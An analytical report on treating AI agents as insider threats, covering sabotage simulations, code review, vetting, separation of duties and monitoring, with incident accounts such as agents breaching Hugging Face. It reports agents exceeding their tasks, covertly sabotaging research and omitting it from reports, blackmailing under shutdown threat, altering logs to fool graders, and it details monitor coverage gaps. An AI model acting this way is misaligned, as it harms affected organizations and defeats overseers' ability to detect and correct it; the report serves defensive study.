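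In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported results from simulations using a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had requested the attack and its targets were out of scope, so these figures measure how often a model goes beyond its assignment, not how often it would do harm within one. They do suggest that a more capable model isn't necessarily more careful about limits it can ignore.

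### What a contrived scenario can show

A simulation like the one with Gemini can show that a behavior is possible. In these runs, at least one model understood a research job well enough to sabotage it quietly with ordinary tools, and left the change out of its report. Someone might have doubted beforehand that a model would do either.

The simulations can't show how often this happens in real work. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they adjusted the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model's clean record may only mean that they hadn't found a version of the scenario in which it would sabotage the job. The samples are also small. By the researchers' statistical method, a model that never sabotaged the job in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16% in that scenario.

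A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, far more often than the models from other companies. It covertly sabotaged the job in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but the difference is too small to mean much, and models don't always write down what they suspect. A suspicious model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, which would make the tests too reassuring. It might also treat the job as a story in which sabotage does no harm, which would make them too alarming.

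Real use is better evidence about frequency, provided someone can see what the models are doing. Anthropic found that when Mythos Preview ignored instructions to get past an obstacle, it was usually open about it. The company's automated monitoring found the model lying about such an action, or trying to make it harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs, which is fewer than 200 cases per 100 million. The figure counts only what the monitoring caught, and Anthropic knows the monitoring has gaps.

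Agents have also caused harm with ordinary permissions in the real world. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives models broad access for personal use. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him personally to make him reverse his decision. It already had the ability to publish, so it didn't need to break into anything.

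### Whether code review can keep up

The volunteer who turned down the pull request, a proposed set of code changes, was doing code review, which software teams have long used to catch bad work by people with valid access. Reviewers can catch problems that access control can't because they look at what a change does. Anthropic has people review code before it enters its shared codebases and counts this among its defenses against backdoors.

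Reviewers have limited time, however. In July 2026, He and colleagues found that pull requests per developer had reached 2.09 times their baseline. If developers spend as many hours on review as before, each request gets slightly less than half as much review time. The pressure on reviewers may be much greater at Anthropic, where each engineer's daily code output has far more than doubled. But pull requests vary in size, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

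More hours would help reviewers catch honest mistakes, but when the author might be misaligned, they also have to look for deliberate flaws. Reviewers normally assume that a colleague wants the code to work, so they concentrate on the parts that look difficult, while a deliberate flaw could be in a part that looks easy. If a reviewer does find the flaw, it will probably look like a bug, and the agent will fix it on request without anyone asking why it was there.

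This weakens one of Anthropic's more persuasive arguments. The company says it needs to catch only a small share of sabotage attempts, because a single clear case would lead it to search for others and restrict the model. If review catches one attempt in ten, a model that makes 20 separate attempts has about an 88% chance of being caught at least once. But the argument works only if someone recognizes the attempt as sabotage. That catch rate also gives little protection against a model that needs to succeed only once, because a single attempt would get through nine times out of ten.

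The usual reply is that people no longer do all the reviewing. Anthropic's automated reviewer looks for bugs, security flaws, and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. The last check is the most useful against sabotage, because a hidden extra effect is one such difference. Automated reviewers don't get tired, and a company can run more of them as the amount of code grows.

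It is uncertain how much this helps against a misaligned author. Anthropic tested its reviewer on past bugs, which were accidental, and it would have missed most of them. In April the reviewer was based on Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview, a more capable model, wrote some of the code. Using a different model as the reviewer avoids some of the problems of letting two copies of one model approve each other's work. But the reviewer may then be less skilled than the author, which would make it easier for the author to hide something.

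With automated tests, nobody has to trust a model's judgment. Anthropic runs some that check whether new code breaks a security rule, such as a rule that two machines must never be able to exchange traffic. A backdoor that opened such a connection would fail the test, however innocent the code looked. But tests cover only the rules that someone thought to write down, and a company loses some of this protection if it lets an agent write the tests along with the code.

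Review can probably keep up where a company can state clearly what the code must never do and the code has to pass through one controlled place. Much infrastructure code meets both conditions. At Anthropic, review covers the large majority of the significant code used directly in developing models and running infrastructure, but only some research code, much of which never enters the main codebase. Early experiments therefore get the least review, and they are where a model could bias safety research.

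Some of that research isn't code. An agent may suggest which idea to test or explain what a result means, and Anthropic expects its monitoring to be less effective there, so it relies more on people checking the work. As of April, it didn't trust Claude to do any critical part of its research without human review or some other way of catching errors. For projects that were a staff member's main priority, it expected that sandbagging was unlikely to lead to a fundamentally wrong conclusion about the whole project, or to make a specific experiment take more than four times as long. A safeguard that should take a month to build could still take four. Anthropic also expects the protection from checking to weaken as its models become more reliable, because people will have less reason to check their work.

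## Which parts of insider-threat programs for people carry over to AI?

Permissions can't separate good work from bad, so employers rely partly on judging the person. They check applicants, watch employees for signs of trouble, and warn that theft or sabotage may lead to dismissal or prison. An insider-threat program combines these measures. An AI developer could run one for its models, but several measures depend on things only people have, such as a past, a salary and a fear of prison.

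### How a program for people works

Martin and Mercer divide the measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures, mainly vetting, come before an organization gives someone access. In-trust measures apply for as long as the person has access. They include software that looks for unusual behavior, confidential channels for reporting worries about a colleague, and "aftercare", which roughly means supporting and managing staff after they are hired. Foundations, such as governance and the organization's culture, support the other two groups.

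Vetting new hires cannot catch those who turn harmful later, as most known insiders did. Someone who passes every check at 25 may have debts or a grudge at 40. Vetting may work better for AI. A misaligned model probably became misaligned in training, so a good enough test could find the problem before the company gives it any access. But models can also go wrong later. Martin and Mercer mention several possible causes, including exposure to new data, interference by an outsider, and well-meaning developers who keep modifying a model's instructions.

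Programs for people are also an unreliable standard to copy. Paul Martin once headed the British body that is now the National Protective Security Authority, and he and Mercer admit that personnel security relies heavily on customs with limited evidence behind them. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a shorter article for the British defense think tank RUSI, they add that practitioners struggle to identify valid early signs of an insider. A company that copies one of these measures for AI therefore can't assume that the measure works on people. But the company can run experiments on its models that would be difficult or unethical with staff.

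### Background checks

Employers vet job applicants by checking their identity, criminal record and job history, and sometimes ask about debts and associates. Martin and Mercer concede that none of these checks maps directly onto an AI system, but they suggest some rough equivalents. A model card, which is a developer's description of a model's purpose and test results, is a kind of CV. The training data are a little like a person's associates. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep a record of models' wrongdoing.

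For a company that buys a model, these checks are weaker than the ones employers run on people. An employer can call the university named on a CV, but a buyer usually has only the developer's word for how training went. A developer that uses its own model is much better placed, because it has the training data and the records of the training process. That is more information than any employer has about an employee's upbringing. But the developer is also vetting its own product, which it wants to pass.

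Psychological assessment carries over badly. In people, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behavior. Researchers have given personality tests to language models too, but the results are patchy and there is no agreement on how to interpret them, partly because a model's "personality" changes with its instructions.

Direct testing is a better replacement for all of these checks. A company can give a model a thousand staged opportunities to steal and see what it does, which no employer can do with an applicant. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests that reproduce the job and surroundings in which the model will work.

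Running many tests can put a low upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior in that situation is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The limit is about 15% after 20 clean runs and about 0.1% after 3,000. Even 0.1% could be too high for a company with many agents. If 30,000 agents each had one opportunity to steal, that rate would mean about 30 thefts.

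This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as at work. Counterintelligence officers have dealt with people who behave differently when tested. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. Graves (2026) concludes in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that a check works only to the extent that the subject can't put on an act for it. Running more tests doesn't solve this, since a model that recognizes one test may recognize all 3,000.

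Researchers can, however, look inside a model in ways that nobody could look inside Ames. Anthropic has a tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. According to Graves, its output suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview believed they were being tested more often than their answers showed. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's output indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. The translation is incomplete and may miss signs of misconduct, but it gives the company a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own answers.

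Governments also repeat their checks, because people change. The U.S. government now vets its cleared workforce continuously, and Graves wants agencies to recheck models whenever the training process changes, a developer discovers a new kind of failure, or the model gets a different job. Rechecking is more urgent with AI than with people, because employees change gradually, while an update can replace a model overnight under the same name and with the same permissions. Martin and Mercer warn that upgrades may get less scrutiny than the original system did, so a company would do better to vet each update as it would a new applicant.

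### Reading motives

Investigators of human insiders look for money troubles, ideology, coercion and wounded pride. A financial investigation helped to catch Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union. A model has no bank account and can't be passed over for promotion, so the warning signs from a person's private life have no counterpart in AI.

Something like a motive can still matter. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, and Claude, in its four incidents, was too willing to do harm to finish a task. But employers want agents that are eager to finish tasks, so eagerness is a poor warning sign. What an agent does when a task conflicts with a limit, including whether it stops and asks, is a more useful sign, and a company can observe it without settling the question of motive.

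Most insider incidents among people don't involve a bad motive. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites a Ponemon report that attributed 53% of incidents to negligence or error, 20% to compromised or manipulated users, and 27% to malice. Kahn (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* that Google DeepMind says most of what its monitors flag comes from agents that misread their instructions or were overeager. The two findings can't be compared closely because one covers incidents and the other covers alerts, but in both cases an investigator who starts by looking for malice will usually be wasting time.

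Aftercare gives managers a chance to help an employee before a problem becomes an incident. The nearest equivalents for AI are rewriting a model's instructions and retraining it. Martin and Mercer speculate that telling a model it is a happy, loyal employee might make it more trustworthy. This would be easy to try, but an instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and a later instruction might override it.

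Retraining changes the model itself. Graves describes research in which Anthropic trained models to handle ethical scenarios better. Training on examples of correct behavior made no noticeable difference, while training on the reasons for that behavior was far more effective. The company could then rerun the old scenarios on the retrained model, which is a much better check than an employer has after an employee takes an ethics course. As with the blackmail tests, though, improvement in the scenarios a developer trains for is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in scenarios the developer hasn't thought of.

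### Deterrence by dismissal or prosecution

Deterrence works on people who have something to lose. An accountant tempted to steal knows she could lose her career and her freedom, and this probably stops many thefts that no control would have blocked. AI agents, by contrast, are like interns "with root access [full control of a computer] and no fear of HR", as Kevin Surace of the security company TokenCore puts it in Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*.

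No court can fine or imprison a model. A company can shut one down, but it is unclear whether the threat of shutdown would deter a model, and in Anthropic's blackmail study it provoked blackmail instead. It would be odd to base a security measure on that threat, even though newer models behave much better in the same scenario.

Human employees can also become a threat when they are dismissed. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that in September 2026 CISA revised its guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020 and added advice on managing the period around involuntary or contentious departures. This period is easier to manage with AI because a company doesn't owe a model notice. It can switch the model off without warning, leaving it no time to misuse its access. In the blackmail scenario, the plan was exposed because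 the model was reading the company's email. Keeping such plans out of files an agent can open would be a simple precaution.

Martin and Mercer redirect deterrence from the AI insider to the people behind it. An organization could try to convince hostile states and criminals that it would detect and expose any attempt to plant or manipulate a model. This might discourage some hijackings, but it would not deter a misaligned model that nobody is directing.

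Reinforcement learning resembles punishment in that it makes low-scoring behavior less likely, but it works only on behavior that a person or program has noticed and scored. The threat of prison, by contrast, can deter a thief who has never been caught. If training penalizes only the sabotage that reviewers detect, it might even favor the sabotage they miss.

### Separation of duties and multi-party authorization

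Separation of duties divides a process so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the clerk who adds a new supplier to the accounts can't also pay that supplier. Like multi-party authorization, this makes a crime harder to commit, because a second person has to join in or make a mistake.

Separation of duties carries over fairly well, because permissions enforce part of it. An agent that can add suppliers but not pay them can't pay itself unless the paying agent cooperates, even if that agent is a copy of it. In July, OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, so a company that divides duties among agents also has to control how they communicate.

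Multi-party authorization depends entirely on the approvers' judgment, and it protects much less when the approvers are copies of the same model. Suppose each of two approvers wrongly accepts 1% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same harmful request once in 10,000 cases. If they are copies with identical flaws, the second approval adds nothing, because the second approver accepts every harmful request that the first accepts, and both fail once in 100 cases.

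Most real pairs of approvers will fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. The chance that both fail is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the first approver's failure rate and *q* is how often the second fails on requests the first got wrong. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 10%, both fail once in 1,000 requests, ten times as often as two independent approvers who each fail 1% of the time. Copies of a model choose their words with some randomness, so they don't always give the same answer, and *q* may be below 100% for them too. People aren't fully independent either, since a manager who sees a trusted colleague's signature may add her own without reading the request.

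A company can estimate *q* by inserting harmful requests and counting how often both approvers accept them. This should work better with models than with people, since a model can judge thousands of requests in a day. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of harm the company inserted. A model might also recognize the test, as it might with flaws planted in a sandbox.

Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other, much as colleagues notice one another's odd behavior. Surace, quoted in Global Security Mag, is stricter. He would let agents do routine work but require a person to approve anything irreversible or highly consequential, using a trusted device and a fingerprint. He rejects approval by another agent because an attacker might control that one too. A person is the approver least likely to share a model's flaws, but someone who reads hundreds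 of requests a day would find it hard to keep a failure rate of 1%, so Surace's rule is practical only if a company keeps the list of actions that need approval short.

### A thousand employees and a thousand copies

Copies also change what the people running an insider-threat program should expect to find. If each of 1,000 employees has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being a bad insider, the chance that all of them are honest is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one bad insider is about 63%. In the comparison case, 1,000 copies of a model replace the employees. The model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the flaw, if present, makes every copy harmful.

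| | 1,000 independent employees | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no bad insider | About 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of at least one | About 63% | 0.1% |
| Average number | 1 | 1 |
| Number when there are any | Usually one or two | 1,000 |

The average number of bad insiders is the same, but the danger is different. A company with human employees will probably have a bad insider at some point and will probably survive. If it uses copies of one AI instead, it will almost certainly have no bad insiders, but if one copy is bad, all thousand are, including the agents that review the work and watch the logs.

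Insider-threat programs for people often look for someone who behaves differently from their peers, such as the only analyst in a team who downloads files at night. This comparison fails if the whole team consists of copies of one AI model that share the same flaw. A company would have to compare its agents with something else, such as an older model or a written description of what the job requires. Vetting is easier, however, because the company can spend its whole budget on one model instead of briefly checking 1,000 people, and what it learns applies to every copy.

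Some agents in a group can misbehave while others don't. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Those agents weren't all based on the same model, and even identical copies get different tasks and read different messages, so a flaw may appear in some and not in others. An attacker can also hijack a single agent, just as someone can bribe a single employee, although a message that deceives one copy has a good chance of deceiving another.

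### Removing access, and what a company can do instead of firing

When an employee leaves, the company collects their badge and closes their accounts. It often doesn't remove old access when someone changes roles within the company, so long-serving staff accumulate access they no longer need. Martin and Mercer expect the same to happen with AI, and point out that a model could speed this up by persuading a manager that it needs more access to do its work.

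The usual remedy is to tie access to a role, so that a receptionist doesn't have a systems administrator's privileges. John Flynn, Google DeepMind's head of security, told Kahn that this breaks down with agents, because one agent may do tasks from several roles, and it may be unclear which employee it is working for. He would rather have access change with each task, so that nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

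In principle, a company can cut off an AI agent much faster than a person, whom it may have to find, escort from the building and deal with through a lawyer. In practice, this works only if the agent has its own credential, rather than a shared one like OpenAI's research jobs had, and the company also removes whatever the agent left for others to use.

A company can also do things with a suspect agent that it can't do with a suspect employee. It can pause the agent mid-action, copy it, and rerun the copy from an earlier point with one detail changed. When Anthropic reran its research model's break-in, it found that the model's decision to stop had been the exception. An investigator who questions an employee gets one version of events and has to decide whether to believe it.

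These methods work best if the company has recorded everything. It can do this with agents, whose commands and messages all pass through software, but not with employees, who can talk in person. Even so, FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a bulletin from a U.S. defense security agency which found that 44% of surveyed organizations had little or no view of what their agents were doing.

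Good records also help with the damage an agent leaves behind. Graves uses the example of an intelligence agency that discovers a model has been slanting its reports. Officials have already made decisions based on those reports, so as well as fixing the model, the agency would need to know which reports it worked on and which judgments to reopen. An AI developer that found a model had tampered with safety research would have to do the same for every experiment the model had worked on.

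Firing a model is harder than firing a person in one respect, because withdrawing a model stops every agent that runs on it. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model that led the July attack, but that was an internal model. Suspending the models that write most of Anthropic's code would disrupt the company far more, and it would be tempted to decide that the evidence wasn't strong enough. Pistillo and colleagues want the U.S. government to define in advance which behavior disqualifies a model from access, and how to contain the model and review the case. Rules written before an incident would make it harder for a company to justify not acting, especially if it also kept another model ready to take over.

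### Who runs the program

Governance carries over to AI with less change than any other part of a human insider-threat program. Someone still has to decide which agents get access, receive reports of odd behavior and take responsibility for the result. BNY, an American bank, launched its first "digital employee" in 2025. According to the bank's chief information officer, BNY onboards and continuously monitors these agents, while its people remain accountable (Fortune, 2026).

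Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, thinks organizations don't need a second program for AI agents, according to SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a column by the head of a company that works on insider risk. He thinks the question for both people and agents is what they do and whether anyone should care. A single program would avoid a gap between two teams when an employee and an agent cause harm together. But human programs bring together security, legal and personnel staff, none of whom can test or retrain a model. People who can would have to join, and Martin and Mercer report that the two professions have mostly ignored each other's subject.

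### The dispute over the comparison

Apollo Research makes the strongest claim for treating AI as an insider. Its memo, by Pistillo and colleagues, reduces the official definition of an insider threat to two elements, authorized access and actions that can damage national security. AI models in government now have that access, and tests have shown that they can take such actions. The memo therefore calls human and AI insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" and proposes that the government extend its existing insider-threat programs to AI. Most of those programs now cover only people. The memo adds that AI may be the greater risk for now, because programs for human insiders are already running. The argument covers only models in high-stakes work for the government and its contractors.

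This argument shows that AI belongs within the scope of these programs, but not that their methods would work on AI. The memo's own recommendations suggest that many wouldn't. It recommends adversarial tests, constant monitoring, and controls that should hold even if a model evades the tests and monitoring. A personnel officer would recognize the purpose of each measure but would have to learn new ways to carry it out.

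Martin and Mercer accept the comparison more cautiously. They cite biologists, who learned to distrust explanations of animal behavior in human terms but also found that animals share some abilities once thought uniquely human. They think the right kind of comparison suggests what to look for, even if the underlying causes are quite different. Graves similarly holds that a model is in a spy's position, with trusted access and a hidden process of judgment, though it isn't a spy. Google DeepMind also treats its agents as potential insider threats but stresses that AI differs systematically from people.

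Guidance on human insiders can serve as a checklist for AI safety cases, even though the analogy is imperfect. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares British government guidance on human insiders with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for an AI at a company it calls RobotCorp. Both treat sabotage as a central danger, but the guidance helped identify two others that the safety case had left out. An AI might influence employees or help a malicious one become more skilled, and it might give an outsider access to the company's systems. The paper calls a scheming AI only "somewhat analogous" to a human insider and notes that some of the dangers may never arise if the AI has no motivation.

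Critics reply that AI is a tool and that comparing it to an employee misleads people about who is responsible. In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group says that AI is "just a piece of software". Nobody can hire it, fire it or hold it accountable, so a person has to be responsible for what it does. The economist Emma Wiles gives the example of a spreadsheet in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Someone who finds an error in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but if the office started calling the spreadsheet Steve, people might eventually blame Steve for the error.

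*Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, by Krass, describes how Wiles and her colleagues tested this on 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. Depending on their group, the researchers told managers that the documents were written by an AI tool, a human colleague named Alex, or an AI team member named Alex-3. Overall, the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. But among managers whose organizations already had AI "employees", those reviewing Alex-3's work checked it about 16% less intensively than those reviewing the tool's.

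Some of the coverage overstates the result. Rogelberg reports that people found fewer errors in the AI employee's work but doesn't mention that this held only for a minority, about 23% of the managers by HRD's account. The experiment also tested the word "employee", which suggests a trusted colleague, whereas a security team that calls an agent a possible insider threat is telling people to trust it less.

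Managers in the study were most careful when they thought a person had done the work. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that organizations delegate to AI employees as they would to people, but don't monitor them "like human subordinates". An insider-threat program would add that monitoring.

In practice, the two sides recommend many of the same controls. Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, describes a language model as a powerful tool that produces likely responses from patterns in human writing. He wants businesses to give it measurable goals and narrow permissions, and to require human approval, all of which an insider-threat officer would also support.

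A company that thinks of its AI agents purely as tools has little reason to check whether they behave better while someone is watching, just as nobody checks a spreadsheet for this. The evidence that some models recognize tests and hide what they have done, whatever the cause, is a good reason to treat them with the suspicion that insider programs apply to people. The critics have the better case on responsibility. An investigation of a human insider can reasonably end with the person who did it, but an investigation of an AI agent should go on to the people who chose the model, gave it access and decided how closely to watch it.

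## Can monitoring catch a harmful AI insider in time?

Permissions can't block misuse of valid access, and AI agents don't fear dismissal or prison, so a company that relies on agents has to watch what they do. Monitoring prevents harm only if somebody notices a harmful action, understands it and stops the agent soon enough. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had evidence of serious misbehavior in their own records for weeks or months before they understood what had happened.

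### How security teams watch employees

A company's computers keep logs of who logged in, which files they opened and which commands they ran. Monitoring software compares this activity with a baseline of what is normal for that person or job, and raises an alert when something looks different. An analyst decides whether the alert matters. If a payroll clerk downloads 4,000 salary records at two in the morning, the clerk's manager might tell the analyst that an audit is due at nine, and the analyst would close the alert. If there is no audit, the analyst passes the case to someone who can suspend the clerk's account.

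Logging is the easiest of these steps to apply to an agent, because all its commands pass through software. But the company has to keep the logs where the agent can't change them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work so that an automatic grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors use.

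Normal behavior is harder to define for an AI agent than for a human employee. A payroll clerk does much the same work every week, but an agent may format a spreadsheet in one hour and search a whole codebase in the next, and a model update may change how it does both. Unusual behavior can also be useful. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, so an alert for every unexpected method would flag good work along with cheating.

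Agents can also do damage before an analyst opens the alert. At 4:35 a.m. UTC on July 11, OpenAI's agents uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face, and three minutes later the dataset made one of the company's servers disclose internal information. Less than half an hour later, the agents had posted working credentials on their message board for other agents to use.

### How many alerts would be real?

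The number of actions is an even bigger problem. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic has on its most-used internal platform, and each takes 60 actions an hour, for a total of 1.8 million. Suppose also that one of those actions is harmful, and that the monitor has a 90% chance of flagging it but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions. Each hour, the monitor would produce about 1,800 false alerts and an average of 0.9 real ones, so only about one alert in 2,000 would be real.

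If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs 150 analysts on duty at all times. Each analyst would see a real alert about once in four weeks of full-time work, and might well dismiss it after so many false alarms.

A monitor that caught every harmful action would hardly change this ratio, because harmful actions are rare. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.001% of harmless actions, it would raise 18 false alerts an hour, and about one alert in 21 would be real.

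It also helps to group alerts by agent. If false alarms were spread randomly, only about one honest agent in the whole company would set off three or more in a given hour, while an agent carrying out a long attack might set off dozens. In practice, false alarms aren't random, since an agent with an odd task may keep triggering the same alert, but monitoring should still be much better at catching a long attack than a single harmful edit. According to rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests.

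Companies can also have a model sort the alerts before people see them. In April, Anthropic described a system like this for its own agents. In the first stage, Claude models acting as monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic they read. That is ten times the false-alarm rate in the example, though some of Anthropic's flags were correct. For one of the two main monitors, a second stage discards 95% of the flags. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week from the whole system.

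Each stage can miss real cases. Anthropic put five transcripts from a simulated attack into a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. In the illustrative company, a filter that performed this well would cut false alerts to 90 an hour, and about one alert in 126 would be real. But the chance of catching the harmful action would fall from 90% to 72%. Five transcripts are too few to show how well the filter works.

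Anthropic's filter has also missed real cases. Mythos Preview twice mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both exchanges, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage focuses on actions that could lead to a catastrophe. The system did surface several of the model's most dangerous actions, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

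### Reviewing actions afterward or blocking them first

Most of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted, when a monitor reads the record minutes or days later. This doesn't slow honest work, and the monitor can see how the whole task turned out, but by then the company can only repair the damage. A blocking monitor checks each action before it runs and can stop it.

Blocking can disrupt legitimate work even when it requires no analyst. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest agent taking 60 actions an hour would be wrongly blocked about once every 17 hours. At 1%, this would happen every 100 minutes. A company could tolerate that if the agent only had to ask for approval or try something else, but not if each block ended the task.

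Blocking is most useful for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent makes a bad change to the code for a sales report, someone can reverse it after reading the log, but nobody can get customer records back once the agent has sent them to a stranger. Anthropic accepts that review after the fact is unsuitable for harm that it can't recover from.

Even quick detection can be too late. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public collection. The collection's security system automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

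Anthropic justifies relying on later review by arguing that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once. Suppose a model attacks with probability *p* at each of *n* opportunities. The chance that it attacks exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). This is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, so it is at most 44% for three opportunities and about 37% for a large number. Otherwise the model never attacks, or it attacks at least twice and gives the monitors another chance to catch it.

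The calculation assumes that the model decides independently each time. It also doesn't help if the first attack does permanent damage, and Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that alter a model's weights or instructions to prevent later ones. Monitors already find kinds of misbehavior that Anthropic tolerates, and Mowshowitz isn't convinced that signs of something worse would stand out from them. In June, OpenAI staff found agents misbehaving and let them carry on, which supports his doubt.

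### OpenAI's missed warnings

Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. This information doesn't seem to have reached the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, who in early July still didn't realize that the board existed or why it mattered that agents were communicating.

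On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and worked out that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't have to stop the run, and the run continued.

Another alert followed on July 5, the day after the agents knocked the package service offline. This time responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

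OpenAI reports no alert during the attack on Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that led to containment came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests from accounts connected to the package service. By 14:43, agents were reading secrets from OpenAI's credential store. Shortly before 16:00, they took over one of the machines running the package service. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two investigations.

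Different steps failed on different dates. In June the monitoring software detected the activity, and people correctly described much of what the agents were doing but didn't treat it as dangerous. Their misjudgment is easier to understand in a hacking test, where agents are supposed to attack computers. OpenAI now says such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

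It is less clear whether anyone lacked the authority to stop the agents in June. OpenAI says only that the on-call staff advised against stopping them, not that they were unable to. But OpenAI's plan to clarify who can pause or end such activity suggests that responsibility was uncertain. In early July, staff clearly had enough authority to shut down the service, but they fixed it and restarted the agents that had broken into it.

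During the Hugging Face attack, nothing alerted OpenAI's staff that its agents were attacking another company, so detection failed. On July 19, detection, interpretation and authority all worked, but too slowly to protect the credentials. Finding every copy of the model took even longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by July 23, but then found another version and shut it down on July 29.

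### The incidents in Anthropic's records

The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months, as the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out. Anthropic began reviewing its old test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the test partner and the affected organizations on July 27. A fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed until August.

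The evidence was easy to understand once somebody looked at it. In all four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, it eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be a real-world attack if it were on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

But only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were involved in these incidents. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. A random 1% sample, for example, would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

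Anthropic was therefore missing an alert. It had the records, interpreted them within about a day, and stopped the tests without trouble. It has said that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Two of the three victim organizations had not detected the activity when Anthropic told them about it, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

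### What Anthropic's monitors cover

Anthropic's automatic monitoring has expanded in 2026. In February, the company's Risk Report listed automatic monitoring of Claude Code use among its safeguards, along with checks on code changes and ordinary security monitoring. The August edition, which covers events up to July 15, describes a broader system. The table shows that system's coverage, as reported by rud.is. Some monitors read only what the model writes, and others also read its instructions and the material it was given.

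| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

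These shares measure coverage of single actions better than coverage of whole tasks. If a monitor reads a random 25% of an agent's actions, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one of any ten. At 0.2%, the chance is 2% for ten actions and 18% for a hundred. Rud.is reports that about half of the text from common agent software reaches a monitor that reads both input and output.

A monitor can read a transcript and still miss harmful behavior. In April, Anthropic's current monitor flagged every transcript in an artificial set of dangerous behavior, but only five of seven real transcripts that staff had identified as reckless or risky. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic keeps the details out of its public reports so that models can't learn them, which is sensible but makes the system harder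 for outsiders to judge.

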